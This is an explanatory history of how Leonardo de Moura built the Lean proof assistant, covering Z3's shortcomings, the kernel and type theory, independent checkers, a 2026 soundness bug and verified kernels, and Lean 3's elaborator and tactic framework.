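# How Leonardo de Moura built the Lean theorem prover, from the first prototype to Lean 3

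## Why de Moura started Lean, and what the first prototype could not do

Lean is a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof that a person writes in a formal language. Leonardo de Moura created it at Microsoft Research in 2013. He is still its chief architect, according to the *About* page of Lean FRO, the non-profit that has developed Lean since 2023. Mathematicians and AI researchers are now its most enthusiastic users, but de Moura began with software in mind. He had spent seven years building Z3, a program that searches for proofs by itself, and he started Lean because of the problems he had found with Z3.

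### Proofs that a computer can check

A proof in a mathematics journal skips most of its steps and leaves the reader to supply them. A formal proof includes every step, and each is either an axiom or follows from earlier steps by a rule from a fixed list, so a machine can check it without understanding the subject. Writing such proofs is tedious. When Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London wrote Lean exercises for his undergraduates, he found that he had to prove that 2 is not equal to 1. Science News' *The Proof in the Code traces efforts to digitally verify mathematical truths* retells this episode from Kevin Hartnett's history of the project.

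An automated prover takes a statement and looks for the answer without human help. Z3 is an SMT solver, a type of automated prover that decides whether a formula about numbers, arrays and similar data can be satisfied. Given x > 3, y > 0 and x + y = 2, an SMT solver reports that no values satisfy all three conditions. Without y > 0, it returns a solution such as x = 4, y = −2. In a proof assistant, the person supplies the argument, and the program checks it and fills in routine parts. This takes the person far more effort, but it works for theorems that no automatic search would prove.

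Lean's formal language is a dependent type theory. Every expression has a type. For example, 3 has the type `Nat` of natural numbers, and a function that doubles a number has the type `Nat → Nat`. The theory is called dependent because a type can depend on a value. *The Lean Theorem Prover* (de Moura, 2015) gives the example of `vector bool 3`, the type of lists of exactly three truth values. Mathematicians often need such types. The integers modulo n form a ring for every positive n, but in HOL, a simpler type theory used by several older proof assistants, no type can depend on a variable n, so a user cannot directly apply a general theorem about rings to them. Jeremy Avigad of Carnegie Mellon University complained that "you can cry and scream and tear your hair out" and the system still will not accept it. In *The Making of Lean*, de Moura (2025) quotes this complaint when discussing his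 decision to support dependent types.

The same language covers statements and proofs. A statement is a type, and the elements of that type are its proofs; a false statement is a type with no elements. The tutorial for the first version, Lean (2014), has a good small case: if p and q both hold, then q and p both hold, or `p ∧ q → q ∧ p`. The arrow of implication is also the arrow of function types, so a proof is a function that turns any proof of `p ∧ q` into a proof of `q ∧ p`:

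```
fun H : p ∧ q, and_intro (and_elimr H) (and_eliml H)
```

Here `H` is a proof of `p ∧ q`. `and_elimr` extracts a proof of the right half, `q`, and `and_eliml` extracts a proof of the left half, `p`. `and_intro` then combines them into a proof of `q ∧ p`. Lean checks a proof by checking its type. If the author had forgotten to swap the halves, the function would have had the type `p ∧ q → p ∧ q`, and Lean would have rejected it as a proof of this theorem.

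The function is a *proof term*, the complete record of a proof. The *kernel* is the part of Lean that checks proof terms, and correctness depends on it alone. De Moura wanted it small enough that other people could easily write their own checkers. The requirement that a simple, independent program can check a system's proofs is called the *de Bruijn criterion*, after the Dutch mathematician Nicolaas de Bruijn.

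Hardly anyone wants to write long proofs as raw terms. A *tactic* is a command that builds part of the term. In the first Lean, a user could give the simplifier, `simp`, a few rules such as `a ∧ a ↔ a`, and it would construct a proof that `a ∧ b ∧ true ∧ b ∧ true ∧ b` is equivalent to `a ∧ b`. The kernel checks the resulting term just as it checks one written by hand, so a bug in the simplifier can make a proof fail but cannot produce a false theorem.

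### What went wrong with Z3

De Moura worked on automated solvers before he started Lean. He told Gigante (2026), in *From SMT Solvers to Lean and the Future of Automated Reasoning*, that he wrote his thesis in Rio de Janeiro on static analysis in compilers, learned about solvers and theorem provers at the research institute SRI, and built an SMT solver there called Yices. Microsoft hired him in 2006 to build another, Z3, which was first released in 2007. De Moura, Bjørner and Wintersteiger (2016) list SAGE, a Microsoft tool that looks for security bugs, among Z3's first clients. SAGE follows a program along one path, collects the conditions that would send it down another, and uses Z3 to find an input that meets them. De Moura (2017) reports in *From Z3 to Lean, Efficient Verification* that Z3 had by then solved more than five billion constraints for SAGE's checks of Windows 8 and Office.

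If Z3 fails to answer a query during bug hunting, only one test is lost. But to verify a program, Z3 has to prove every formula that a tool generates from the programmer's annotations, which state what each part of the code should do. These formulas are full of "for all" statements. In his 2025 history, de Moura lists three problems with this approach: unstable proofs, opaque proofs and poor scaling. He had already named instability and scaling in 2017, as problems in the verification of Microsoft's Hyper-V, which runs virtual machines, and in the Ironclad, IronFleet and Everest projects.

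A proof is unstable when a change that should not matter breaks it. Renaming a variable, for example, can change the solver's search so that a proof that used to succeed runs out of time. Z3's own developers had to allow for luck. *The Strategy Challenge in SMT Solving*, by de Moura and Passmore, gives in full the strategy with which Z3 won the linear integer arithmetic division of the 2011 SMT competition. For one class of problems, the strategy runs the solver for five seconds with the random seed 200 and later, if that has failed, for fifteen seconds with the seed 300.

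Z3's output can be opaque to the user. When it finds that a formula has no solution, the "proof" may be only a list of the assumptions it used. The search is just as opaque. De Moura and Passmore knew of no SMT solver whose documentation fully described how it simplifies a formula before the search begins. Users got settings instead, and the number of options in Z3 rose from 40 in version 1.0 to 284 in version 3.0. But "I want to implement my own search strategy," wrote one of the users whose feedback de Moura put on his slides.

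"For all" statements are the main obstacle to scaling. To use a fact about every x, Z3 has to choose particular values of x, which it does by matching patterns against terms it already has. Suppose that f(f(x)) > f(x) for every x, that the pattern is f(x), and that the program mentions f(0). Matching gives f(f(0)) > f(0), which contains a new term, f(f(0)), that also matches the pattern, and so on without end. Few real sets of axioms loop this plainly, but a large program has many quantified facts, and they can produce so many instances that Z3 exceeds any time limit.

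### Automation that users can steer

*The Strategy Challenge*, which came out in 2013, was de Moura's first answer. He and Grant Passmore, of Cambridge and Edinburgh, called on developers of SMT solvers to let users control the heuristics, and they took the means from proof assistants. Robin Milner had introduced tactics in the Edinburgh LCF system of the 1970s, along with *tacticals*, which combine small tactics into larger ones. De Moura and Passmore adapted both to SMT. Their running example is a goal with three conditions:

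a = b + 1, (a < 0 or a > 0), b > 3

A tactic called `elim` uses the equation to eliminate a, which leaves (b + 1 < 0 or b + 1 > 0) and b > 3. A second tactic, `split-or`, then splits this into two goals, one for each side of the "or". The first goal has no solution, because b + 1 < 0 contradicts b > 3. The second has a solution, for instance b = 4, and a function produced by `elim` turns it into a solution of the original problem, with a = 5. The user decides which tactics run and in what order, and the tacticals keep the bookkeeping sound.

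The choice of order mattered greatly. On 5,938 benchmark problems in linear integer arithmetic, with a ten-minute limit for each, Z3's basic strategy failed on 978 and a strategy that combined several tactics failed on 234. In one family of 319 software verification problems, failures fell from 206 to none because a tactic switched off one technique, Gomory cuts. Experts picked these strategies for benchmarks they knew well, so the figures are better evidence of how much the hidden choices could affect results than of how well an ordinary user would choose.

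De Moura and Passmore let users rearrange the big engines but not change their insides. Lean was meant to go further. In *Lean*, a talk for the project's tenth birthday, its other long-standing developer, Ullrich (2024), presents the system as an answer to the Strategy Challenge. Ullrich describes the original purpose as "white-box automation". Unlike with a stand-alone, black-box solver, users would be able to look inside the automation, direct it and add their own.

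Of Z3's three faults, this design addresses opacity most directly. It also helps with instability, because the kernel can check a finished proof term without repeating the search that found it, although a changed program still needs a new proof. It helps least with scaling, since a person now has to divide a large problem into lemmas. De Moura has kept working on scaling. In August 2025 Lean gained `grind`, a tactic by him and Kim Morrison that uses methods from SMT solvers. It solves one algebraic example in milliseconds and produces a proof term with more than 20,000 parts for the kernel to check.

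### July or autumn 2013

In July 2013 Avigad asked de Moura whether there was a story behind the name "Lean". De Moura replied that Z3 was too big and full of unnecessary optimizations, and that he wanted the new system to be smaller and simpler and the new code to be clean. In both 2017 and 2025, however, he said that he and Soonho Kong started coding in the autumn.

The project's files explain most of the gap. The licence file in the Lean (2013) repository dates from 15 July, and there was source code by August. By 2 September the code included natural numbers and a parser. Kong, a doctoral student of Edmund Clarke who came to Microsoft as an intern, appears in the kernel's log by 13 September. The name and the repository therefore date from July, and autumn is best read as the start of the joint work, when some code already existed.

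Avigad became Lean's first user a few months later. He and de Moura had met in 2007, when de Moura lectured on SMT solving in Clarke's course. Early in 2014, they and Kong wrote the "about" page of Lean's first website. De Moura intended Lean for both software verification and formal mathematics, but its first serious trial was in mathematics because Avigad was its only outside user.

### Lean 0.1

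The first release, Lean 0.1, came out in 2014, and people loosely call it Lean 1. It could already handle ordinary mathematical arguments. The tutorial defines a number as even if it is twice some other number, then proves that the sum of two even numbers is even by writing them as a = 2·w1 and b = 2·w2 and calculating that a + b = 2·w1 + 2·w2 = 2·(w1 + w2). Avigad went further and proved in Lean 0.1 that there are infinitely many primes.

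There were few built-in tactics, and anyone who wanted more wrote them in Lua, a small scripting language. Lean's *Lua API documentation*, begun in November 2013, promised access to most of Lean's components. This gave de Moura his white box, but users had to work in two languages, and Lua treated Lean's terms as raw data. In a later edition of the documentation, the identity function, `fun x : A, x` in Lean, is written `mk_lambda("x", A, Var(0))`, where the 0 refers to the variable of the nearest enclosing function. The same page warns that writing complicated functions this way is very error-prone. Users could not write tactics in Lean itself until Lean 3.

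Lean 0.1's lack of inductive types was a more serious limitation. A user defines an inductive type by listing the ways to build its elements. For the natural numbers, these are zero and the successor of a number already built. From this list, a system can derive the rules for induction and recursion. Without inductive types, adding a new kind of data meant that either the user had to postulate it with the commands `variable` and `axiom`, or de Moura had to build it into Lean. Postulating it was risky because contradictory axioms can be used to prove anything.

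The problem became acute when de Moura added dependent pairs to the kernel on 3 February 2014. In a dependent pair, the type of the second component depends on the first. Examples are a number n with a list of length n, and a number with a proof that it is even. Much of that week's work in Lean's *Commit graph* (2014), the log of changes to the code, followed from this addition. The elaborator, which fills in the details a user omits, needed new code for pairs, and so did the parser and the procedure that matches terms containing unknowns. Sum types, whose elements come from either of two given types, required a separate addition on 5 February.

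Even stating when two pairs are equal was difficult. The pairs (n, v) and (m, w), where v is a list of length n and w a list of length m, should be equal if n = m and v = w. But ordinary equality compares only things of the same type, and v and w have different types until someone proves that n = m, so "v = w" is not yet a valid statement. *feat(builtin): simulate subtypes using sigma types* (de Moura, 2014) solves this with a new axiom for pairs, which relies on a second, *heterogeneous* equality that can hold between things of different types. It also simulates subtypes, such as the even numbers among the natural numbers, as pairs of a value and a proof, which took a file of 58 lines with eight theorems proved by hand.

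Heterogeneous equality also caused problems. To avoid paradoxes, type theory sorts types into levels called universes: `Nat` belongs to `Type`, `Type` to `Type 1`, and so on. Some of Lean's axioms produced equalities at the top level even when the types were small, and de Moura found no way to move them to a lower level. On 26 January he had described a clean solution, which was to let definitions take the level as a parameter, as in the proof assistant Agda, but he had put it aside because it would require a big rewrite. According to the kernel's log, Lean's *Commit graph* (2014), he tried a workaround on 7 February by putting heterogeneous equality back into the kernel as a special kind of expression, three weeks after taking it out. This was an odd change, since the kernel was supposed to be minimal. By 18 March he was adding the level parameters after all.

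De Moura said he dropped Lean 0.1 because building dependent pairs without inductive types "was a disaster", and his verdict on the slide was "It is a piece of crap". The log supports this explanation, although the universes were evidently a second reason to start again. He was milder with Gigante, calling Lean 0.1 just a prototype for learning the basics of type theory. By the end of April 2014, its tutorial included a warning that major modifications were under way.

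The new kernel had inductive types, and that September the library file by de Moura, Avigad and van Doorn (2014) defined dependent pairs in two lines. One line names the type `sigma B`, and the other gives the only way to build an element of it:

```
dpair : Πx : A, B x → sigma B
```

An x of type A and a term of type B x together form a pair. From that two-line definition, Lean generated the rule for taking pairs apart, and users could prove a theorem about when two pairs are equal without an axiom specific to pairs.

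## Lean 2 and the CADE 2015 paper: the type theory and the trusted kernel

The two-line definition of pairs comes from Lean 2, the rewrite that replaced the prototype in 2014. Reviewers turned down the first paper about Lean, which was de Moura's first rejection in more than ten years. One of them asked, "Why do we need another proof assistant?" The question was reasonable, since Coq (now called Rocq) already offered a very similar type theory and had been in development for decades. De Moura and his colleagues then wrote a system description, a paper that reports on a working program, and CADE, a leading conference on automated deduction, accepted it for its August 2015 meeting.

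The same paper won CADE's *Skolem Award* in 2025. The award goes to a paper from the conference ten years earlier that has become one of the most influential in the field. At the 2015 conference, where de Moura presented Lean, a committee that included him gave one of the awards to de Bruijn's 1968 paper on Automath, an early language for proofs that a computer can check.

### What the kernel contains

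In *The Lean Theorem Prover (system description)*, de Moura, Kong and colleagues describe a kernel with two layers. The first, about 6,000 lines of C++, contains the type checker and the code for handling terms and declarations. The second adds inductive types in another 700 lines. Declarations can only be axioms, definitions or inductive types. The kernel checks each new declaration and adds it to the list of those it has already accepted.

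Some of those 6,000 lines are there for the elaborator, which uses the same type checker while it works out what the user left out. The type checker therefore has to handle terms that still contain unknowns. An independent checker receives only complete terms, so it can omit that code.

The kernel can also leave out *macros*, which are compact stand-ins for longer terms. Each macro comes with one procedure that computes its type and another that expands it into an ordinary term. Macros save time and memory, but a bug in either procedure could make the kernel accept a false proof. De Moura and colleagues therefore gave every macro a numeric trust level and let the user set a limit when starting the kernel. A kernel with limit 3 accepts only macros of levels 0, 1 and 2. With limit 0 it accepts none, so every macro has to be expanded before the check. A user can work quickly with macros and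 then recheck the finished proof without them.

### Prop and the universes

`Prop` is the type of all statements, and in Lean 2 it was configurable. Whoever set up the kernel could make it *impredicative*, so that a statement about all statements, such as "for every statement p, p implies p", is itself a statement. They could also make it *proof-irrelevant*, so that any two proofs of the same statement count as equal. Mathematicians usually want this. If an even number is a pair of a number and a proof that it is even, then 4 with one proof should be the same even number as 4 with another.

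Lean's standard library used both options, which gave a version of the Calculus of Inductive Constructions, the theory behind Coq. A second library switched both off, which gave a version of the type theory of the Swedish logician Per Martin-Löf. That library was for homotopy type theory (HoTT), where two proofs of an equality can differ, much as two different paths can join the same points. Lean 3 dropped it. De Moura told the CADE audience that experimental versions were easy to build, giving the example of a request from the logician Steve Awodey for an impredicative `Prop` that treated different proofs as distinct.

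De Moura and colleagues number the universes from 0, and universe 0 is `Prop` when the kernel includes `Prop`. The type of natural numbers lies in universe 1, which is itself a type in universe 2. In Coq, a type in universe 1 also belongs to universe 2. Lean's universes are not cumulative in this way, so a term has only one type, though that type can be written in different ways. This makes checking simpler, but a user who needs the natural numbers in universe 2 must wrap them in a new type. Level parameters, which de Moura had put off adding to the prototype, reduce this inconvenience by letting a single definition, such as that of the identity function, work in every universe.

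The kernel also has to decide where a function type belongs. Suppose that A is in universe u and B in universe v. The type of functions from A to B would normally go in the larger of the two, max u v. But in Lean a proof of "for every x in A, B holds" is also a function, and for these statements the larger universe is the wrong answer. Lean uses a modified maximum:

```
imax u v = 0          if v = 0
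imax u v = max u v    otherwise
```

In the theorem "for every natural number n, n + 0 = n", the natural numbers are in universe 1 and the equation, a proposition, is in universe 0. Since imax 1 0 = 0, the whole theorem is also a proposition. The ordinary maximum would put it in universe 1 with the data types. It would then lose proof irrelevance, and users could not join it to another statement with "and", which accepts only members of `Prop`. The imax rule also makes "for every proposition p, p implies p" a proposition, although it ranges over all of `Prop`.

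For data, `imax` gives the ordinary maximum. A function that assigns the type `vector bool n` to each natural number n takes its input from a type in universe 1 and returns a type. The collection of such types lies in universe 2, so the function's type lies in universe `imax 1 2` = 2. In a general definition, v may be a parameter that stands for 0 in one use and 2 in another, so the kernel cannot always calculate the result at once. It then keeps the expression `imax u v` until there is enough information to simplify it.

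### Addition without recursion in the kernel

A Lean 2 user could define addition by two equations:

```
definition add : nat → nat → nat
| add n zero     := n
| add n (succ m) := succ (add n m)
```

The second equation uses `add` to define `add`. Definitions like this are dangerous if nobody checks that they terminate. If a system accepted a function with f(n) = f(n) + 1, a user could subtract f(n) from both sides and prove that 0 = 1. Coq's kernel has recursive functions and pattern matching built in, along with a termination checker that rejects definitions like that of f. A bug in any of these can make Coq accept a false theorem. According to *Lean4Lean*, a paper by Mario Carneiro, who was a student of Avigad's when he first worked on Lean's theory, periodic news of such bugs influenced Lean's design. The 2024 version of the paper attributes the bugs to the many interacting features in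 Coq's kernel.

Lean 2's kernel had none of the three. Instead it used the rule for induction and recursion that Lean derives from each inductive type, a function called the type's *eliminator*. For the natural numbers it is `nat.rec`. It needs a value `a` for zero and a step `f`, which takes a number k and the result for k and returns the result for k + 1:

```
nat.rec a f zero     = a
nat.rec a f (succ k) = f k (nat.rec a f k)
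```

Before the kernel sees the definition of addition, Lean translates it into a term that uses the eliminator. Leaving out some auxiliary definitions, the result is:

```
definition add (n m : nat) : nat :=
nat.rec n (fun k r, succ r) m
```

The starting value is n, and the step adds one to the previous result. To compute 3 + 2, the kernel unfolds `nat.rec 3 f 2` to `succ (nat.rec 3 f 1)`, then to `succ (succ (nat.rec 3 f 0))`, and finally to `succ (succ 3)`, which is 5. Every step removes one `succ` from the second number, so the computation has to stop. The definition f(n) = f(n) + 1 has no such translation, so Lean reports an error.

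The translator does much more work when types depend on values. For example, De Moura and colleagues define a function `map` that combines two lists of the same length n, element by element. The user gives one equation for two empty lists and one for two non-empty lists. The translator has to prove that the mixed cases cannot occur, because the lengths would differ, and they admit that this takes a lot of boilerplate. All of this happens outside the kernel, so a bug in the translator is no more dangerous than one in the simplifier, although it could produce a function that the user did not intend.

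### What the consistency proof assumes

Even a bug-free kernel would be useless if its rules contradicted each other. Carneiro's master's thesis, *The Type Theory of Lean*, proves that Lean 3's rules are consistent if a certain form of set theory is. Carneiro (2019) announced the thesis to Lean's users in *Type theory of Lean*, just after delivering it.

The proof translates Lean into sets. A type becomes a set, and a term of that type becomes one of its elements. A false statement becomes the empty set and a true one becomes a set with a single element, which suits a theory in which all proofs of a statement are equal. Carneiro then shows that Lean's rules respect the translation. If someone could prove a false statement in Lean, the proof would translate into an element of the empty set, which has none.

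The universes require assumptions beyond ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. Each universe has to be interpreted as a set so large that function types and similar constructions formed inside it stay inside it, and ZFC cannot prove that such sets exist. Carneiro therefore assumes *inaccessible cardinals*, infinite sizes that no such construction can reach from below. Lean has a universe for every natural number, so for each n he adds to ZFC the assumption that n inaccessible cardinals exist. A single Lean proof uses finitely many universes, so it needs only finitely many of these cardinals.

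Set theorists have studied inaccessible cardinals for about a century, and most regard them as a mild assumption. Lean needs an assumption nearly this strong. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) recommends a 1997 paper by Benjamin Werner, who translated in both directions between ZFC and the type theory on which Lean is based. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (2026) credits Werner and Carneiro with showing that Lean's theory and ZFC with infinitely many inaccessible cardinals are equiconsistent, meaning that a contradiction in either would lead to one in the other.

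However, Carneiro's proof was on paper, and *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2025) notes that nobody had yet formalized it. The proof also concerns Lean's rules, which a programmer could implement incorrectly even if they are consistent. The de Bruijn criterion was meant to protect against such errors.

### Independent checkers and the "bloated" kernel

By the time of the CADE talk, Daniel Selsam of Stanford had written a reference checker in fewer than 2,000 lines of Haskell, and it could check the 35,000-line standard library in under two minutes. Lean 2 therefore met the criterion, since one person could write a checker that was fast enough to use. Checkers from the Lean 3 years include Selsam's `tc`, also in Haskell, and Gabriel Ebner's `trepplein`, in Scala. De Moura's 2018 slides, *past, present and future*, list the small kernel and two external checkers among Lean's goals, with the motto "Hack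 without fear", meaning that contributors could experiment freely with everything outside the kernel.

Thomas Hales proved the Kepler conjecture on the densest packing of spheres and then led the project that formalized the proof, mostly in HOL Light, a proof assistant whose kernel is only a few hundred lines long. His September 2018 review of Lean listed a bloated kernel first among its drawbacks. Buzzard (2018), in *Hales' review of Lean*, asked other users what they thought, and Simon Hudon, a Lean programmer, answered, "Bloated compared to what?" Hudon argued that Lean was hard to compare with HOL Light and Isabelle because their logics were different. Compared with Coq, he said, Lean had removed termination checking, pattern matching and coinductive types (types with possibly infinite elements, such as endless streams) from the kernel "to great benefit". De Moura's slides from the month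 before support his point about coinductive types, since they show that Johannes Hölzl had added coinductive predicates to Lean in about 800 lines without changing the kernel.

Hudon was right about Coq, but Hales was comparing Lean with the simplest systems available, and it was large by that standard. Even so, according to *Lean4Lean*, nobody reported a soundness bug, which would let a false theorem through, in the Lean 3 kernel throughout its release history. This is good evidence that ordinary use did not run into such bugs, but weaker evidence that none existed, since few people were trying to break the kernel.

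### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance, that Lean 4 accepted. The conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan traced the "disproof" to a bug in the kernel. De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, reports that the developers had a fix an hour after Gopinathan's report.

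The bug was in the code for *nested* inductive types, in which the type being defined appears inside another type. One example is a tree whose branches form a list of smaller trees. Lean 4's kernel handles such a type by building an equivalent group of ordinary inductive types, but it failed to check some of the arguments when doing so. De Moura stresses that this was a programming mistake and that Lean's theory was sound.

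Lean 3 also supported nested types, but its kernel did not. A separate *inductive compiler* translated them into ordinary inductive types, as Lean 2 translated the equations for addition, and the kernel checked the result. Lean 4 moved this work into the kernel, so the code that failed in 2026 departed from the policy Hudon had defended in 2018.

An outside checker should have caught the mistake. The main one, Chris Bailey's `nanoda`, is an independent kernel written in Rust, and it did make the check that Lean's kernel lacked. But the false proof also passed a week-old version of `nanoda`, which had an unrelated bug that its developers had since fixed. Carneiro's checker, `lean4lean`, had the same bug as the official kernel because he had ported that part of the code from it. The de Bruijn criterion therefore gives protection only if the second checker is up to date and was written independently.

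### Are proof terms worth their cost?

The episode prompted Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, to argue in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that a proof assistant does not need to keep proof terms at all. In Milner's LCF design, only the kernel's rules of inference can create a value of the theorem type, so any value of that type must be a theorem and the program can discard its proof. Paulson compares proof terms to a spare car that a driver tows everywhere and that fails to start when the first one breaks down. Storing them uses a great deal of memory, and he knew of no case in which an independent checker had detected a soundness error that a kernel had missed.

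Paulson also objected to what type theorists put in their kernels. Isabelle constructs recursive functions and data types from a few basic axioms. This takes a lot of tedious work, but a mistake in the construction cannot lead to a contradiction. He was unsure why dependent type theories could not do the same.

De Moura drew the opposite lesson about independent checkers in his postmortem two days later. Getting past both programs had required a different bug in each. Meanwhile, Selsam, by then at OpenAI, had helped the Lean developers search the kernel with an AI specialized in cybersecurity. They found several more mistakes, and `nanoda` caught all of them. According to Lean's release notes, some of the kernel's soundness bugs also affected `comparator`, a tool for checking untrusted proofs, unless the user also ran an external checker such as `nanoda`.

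These results do not supply the historical example that Paulson asked for, because people found the errors by searching for them and no outside checker had flagged them. They do show that an independent checker usually works when the kernel fails. Paulson's complaint about the size of the kernel is better supported. A tool that Joachim Breitner of the Lean FRO announced on 17 August even suggests that Lean's kernel could be much smaller. Breitner (2026) explains in *Riemann con leche* that the tool can construct any inductive type that Lean allows from five basic ones, and that it proves that the usual rules hold for the result. However, someone has to prove and apply these rules as equations, whereas Lean's kernel uses them automatically when it computes.

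### Verified kernels

Breitner built that tool while working toward a checker proven never to accept a false proof. Adding more checkers only makes it less likely that a false proof will pass them all. On 30 July he had asked Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to modify `nanoda` so that it justified each of its steps in a simple system of set theory. The modified program could handle a sizeable part of mathlib, the community's library of formalized mathematics, but the extra bookkeeping made it too slow to be practical. The alternative was to prove the checker correct once, in advance.

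De Moura (2026) announced the result, `con-leche`, on 15 October in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*. Claude wrote the kernel and its consistency proof under Breitner's close supervision. The theorem is that every collection of declarations `con-leche` accepts has a model in set theory. The model follows Carneiro's, so his 2019 argument became part of a computer-checked proof about a working program. `con-leche` checks all of mathlib, 2.5 million lines, in about 100 seconds on eight threads and executes about a third fewer instructions than the official kernel.

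The proof still depends on the consistency of the set theory and on the official Lean kernel, which checked it. It does not cover the compiler that turns `con-leche` into machine code, or the runtime system. Breitner therefore used AI to translate the kernel into Rust, as `con-ron`, and then proved with a verification tool called Aeneas that the translation follows the original algorithm. If a false proof relied on a fault in Lean's compiler, Rust's compiler would be very unlikely to have the same fault. Lean now ships with both kernels, along with `nanoda` and `lean4lean`, and a single command checks a project with all of them.

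The first prominent test came within weeks, in November, when Levent Alpöge published an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis in Lean and people who wanted to check it used `con-leche`. Proof size is now a harder problem than trust. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has more than 13 million lines and another recent project has more than 50 million. De Moura concedes that the current way of exporting proofs to external checkers does not scale to that size.

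## From Lean 2 to Lean 3: what was rewritten and what broke

De Moura began Lean 3 in 2016. It kept the type theory of Lean 2's standard library, and most of the rewriting was outside the kernel. He replaced the elaborator, which infers what a user has left out, and let users write tactics in Lean itself. But people had to rebuild Lean 2's library, and those working on homotopy type theory lost official support.

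### One large constraint problem

When a user joins two lists by writing `append s t`, the function also needs the type of their elements. Lean 2's elaborator represented that type with an unknown, `?M`. The first list had to have the type `list ?M`, so if it was a list of natural numbers, `?M` was `nat`. *Elaboration in Dependent Type Theory* (de Moura, Avigad and colleagues, 2015) describes how Lean 2 turned an entire definition or proof into constraints like this one, sometimes hundreds for a single proof, and solved them together. Some constraints required two expressions to be equal, while others offered a choice, such as whether `++` joined lists or tuples.

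In the hardest constraints, the unknown was a function. De Moura gave an example at CADE. Suppose `e` is a proof of a = b and `H` is a proof of R (f a a) a, where R is a relation and f a function. The term `subst e H` replaces a with b in the statement that `H` proves. But a occurs there three times, and the term doesn't specify which occurrences to replace. There are eight possibilities, from leaving the statement unchanged to turning it into R (f b b) b.

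The answer depends on what the user is trying to prove. If it is R (f a b) a, the elaborator needs a function `?T` that satisfies two constraints:

```
?T a = R (f a a) a
?T b = R (f a b) a
```

Lean 2 solved these with a variation of an algorithm by Gérard Huet. Both right-hand sides begin with R, so the elaborator tries a `?T` of the form `fun x, R (?P x) (?Q x)`, which leaves two smaller unknowns. The constraints on `?Q` are now `?Q a = a` and `?Q b = a`. The identity function satisfies the first but turns the second into `b = a`, so the elaborator backtracks and tries the function that always returns a, which satisfies both. The same method applied to `?P` keeps the first a inside f and replaces the second with x. The solution is `fun x, R (f a x) a`, so only the middle a becomes b.

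In a long proof, a wrong guess may not cause a contradiction until many unrelated guesses later. Lean 2's elaborator therefore recorded which guesses each constraint depended on. When it found a contradiction, it went back to the latest guess that had contributed, skipping any unrelated guesses made since. This technique is called *nonchronological backtracking* and came from constraint solvers. The elaborator also handled the easiest constraints first. By December 2015, Lean 2 could compile its standard library of 41,700 lines in 71 seconds, but it needed more than 36 minutes without one shortcut for substituting variables.

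The search worked worst when the user had made a mistake. The elaborator could stop at the first solution if the proof was correct, but an incorrect proof might have no solution, and the elaborator could spend a huge amount of time trying alternatives before it failed. De Moura and colleagues had to limit the number of steps and leave out some possibilities. For example, b − a is defined as b + (−a), and some constraints can be solved only by expanding that definition first. Trying to expand every definition made the search too large, so Lean 2 tried it only with definitions marked `reducible`.

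### What the simpler elaborator gave up

In his history of the project, de Moura describes Lean 3's elaborator as simpler and "without backtracking search". It offered several elaboration strategies, and an attribute on each function selected one. The attribute `elab_as_eliminator` was for functions such as `subst` and induction rules, where Lean has to find an unknown function like `?T`.

Kyle Miller (2025), a Lean developer, explains that Lean now handles such cases by replacing the relevant expression in the statement the user wants to prove with a variable. In the example, the statement is R (f a b) a and the expression is b, so this rule gives `fun x, R (f a x) a` directly. Lean 2 had to search for the same function.

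The rule can fail where a search would succeed. Suppose `H` proves `R a b` and the user wants `R b b`. Replacing every `b` gives `fun x, R x x`, which would require a proof of `R a a`, but `H` is not one. A search could also find `fun x, R x b`, which works. Under the simpler rule, the user has to supply that function or prove the statement another way.

Users sometimes had to choose the strategy too. Barton (2018) wanted to define the map from the integers modulo nk to the integers modulo n. Lean rejected the definition under the attribute `elab_as_eliminator` but accepted it under `elab_with_expected_type`.

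In return, a mistake no longer made Lean search through combinations of guesses for the whole proof. But elaboration could still be slow. In the discussion of Hales's review that Buzzard started in 2018, Carneiro said everyone had seen simple proofs that inexplicably took several seconds. Lean 3 still backtracked when it searched for algebraic structure, such as the multiplication on a given type. One of Buzzard's files compiled only after Patrick Massot, a mathematician who used Lean, raised the depth limit for this search to 41. Massot suspected Lean needed the extra depth to abandon a bad search path.

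### Tactics written in Lean

The main reason for retiring Lean 2 was its limited tactic support, rather than its elaborator. De Moura told Gigante that Lean 2 was usable and had "maybe thirty users", but lacked a good tactic framework. Users could combine basic tactics such as `apply` and `rewrite`, but could not program new ones in Lean. Adam Chlipala of MIT, whose textbook on Coq relies heavily on a custom tactic called `crush`, told de Moura, "You need a real tactic framework in Lean".

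De Moura responded by making Lean a programming language. *A Metaprogramming Framework for Formal Verification* (Ebner, Ullrich and colleagues, 2017) explains that Lean 3 compiles each definition to bytecode, which a virtual machine runs. In August 2016 Avigad told Gabriel Ebner, who soon joined the project, that this was faster than Python. Programs could also use Lean's internal data. The type `expr` represents Lean's own terms, and `tactic_state` holds the current goals and hypotheses. The Lua interface had required users to build terms piece by piece, but in Lean 3 they could write an ordinary Lean expression with a quotation mark in front.

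Definitions that use these internals are marked with the keyword `meta`. They may also call themselves without a guarantee that they will stop. In a proof, this would allow the contradictory f(n) = f(n) + 1, so Lean keeps `meta` definitions out of the logic.

The tactic `assumption` shows how this works. It looks for a hypothesis that is exactly what the user wants to prove. With some names changed and its error message left out, the program is:

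```
meta def find : expr → list expr → tactic expr
| goal []          := failed
| goal (h :: rest) :=
  do t ← infer_type h,
     (unify goal t >> return h) <|> find goal rest

meta def assumption : tactic unit :=
do hyps ← local_context,
   goal ← target,
   h ← find goal hyps,
   exact h
```

The arrow `←` stores a result, `>>` means "and then", and `<|>` means "or else". Suppose that p and q are statements, h1 is a proof of p, h2 is a proof of q, and the user wants to prove q. `assumption` collects p, q, h1 and h2 and passes them to `find`, which compares the type of each one with the goal. The type of p and of q is `Prop`, and the type of h1 is p, so none of these match. The type of h2 is q, so `find` returns h2, and `exact` uses it as the proof.

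Suppose a bug made the tactic build its proof from h1. The finished term would have type p, but the theorem requires q, so the kernel would reject it. The kernel would also reject an incorrect proof caused by a bug in the bytecode compiler or the virtual machine, because it examines only the finished term.

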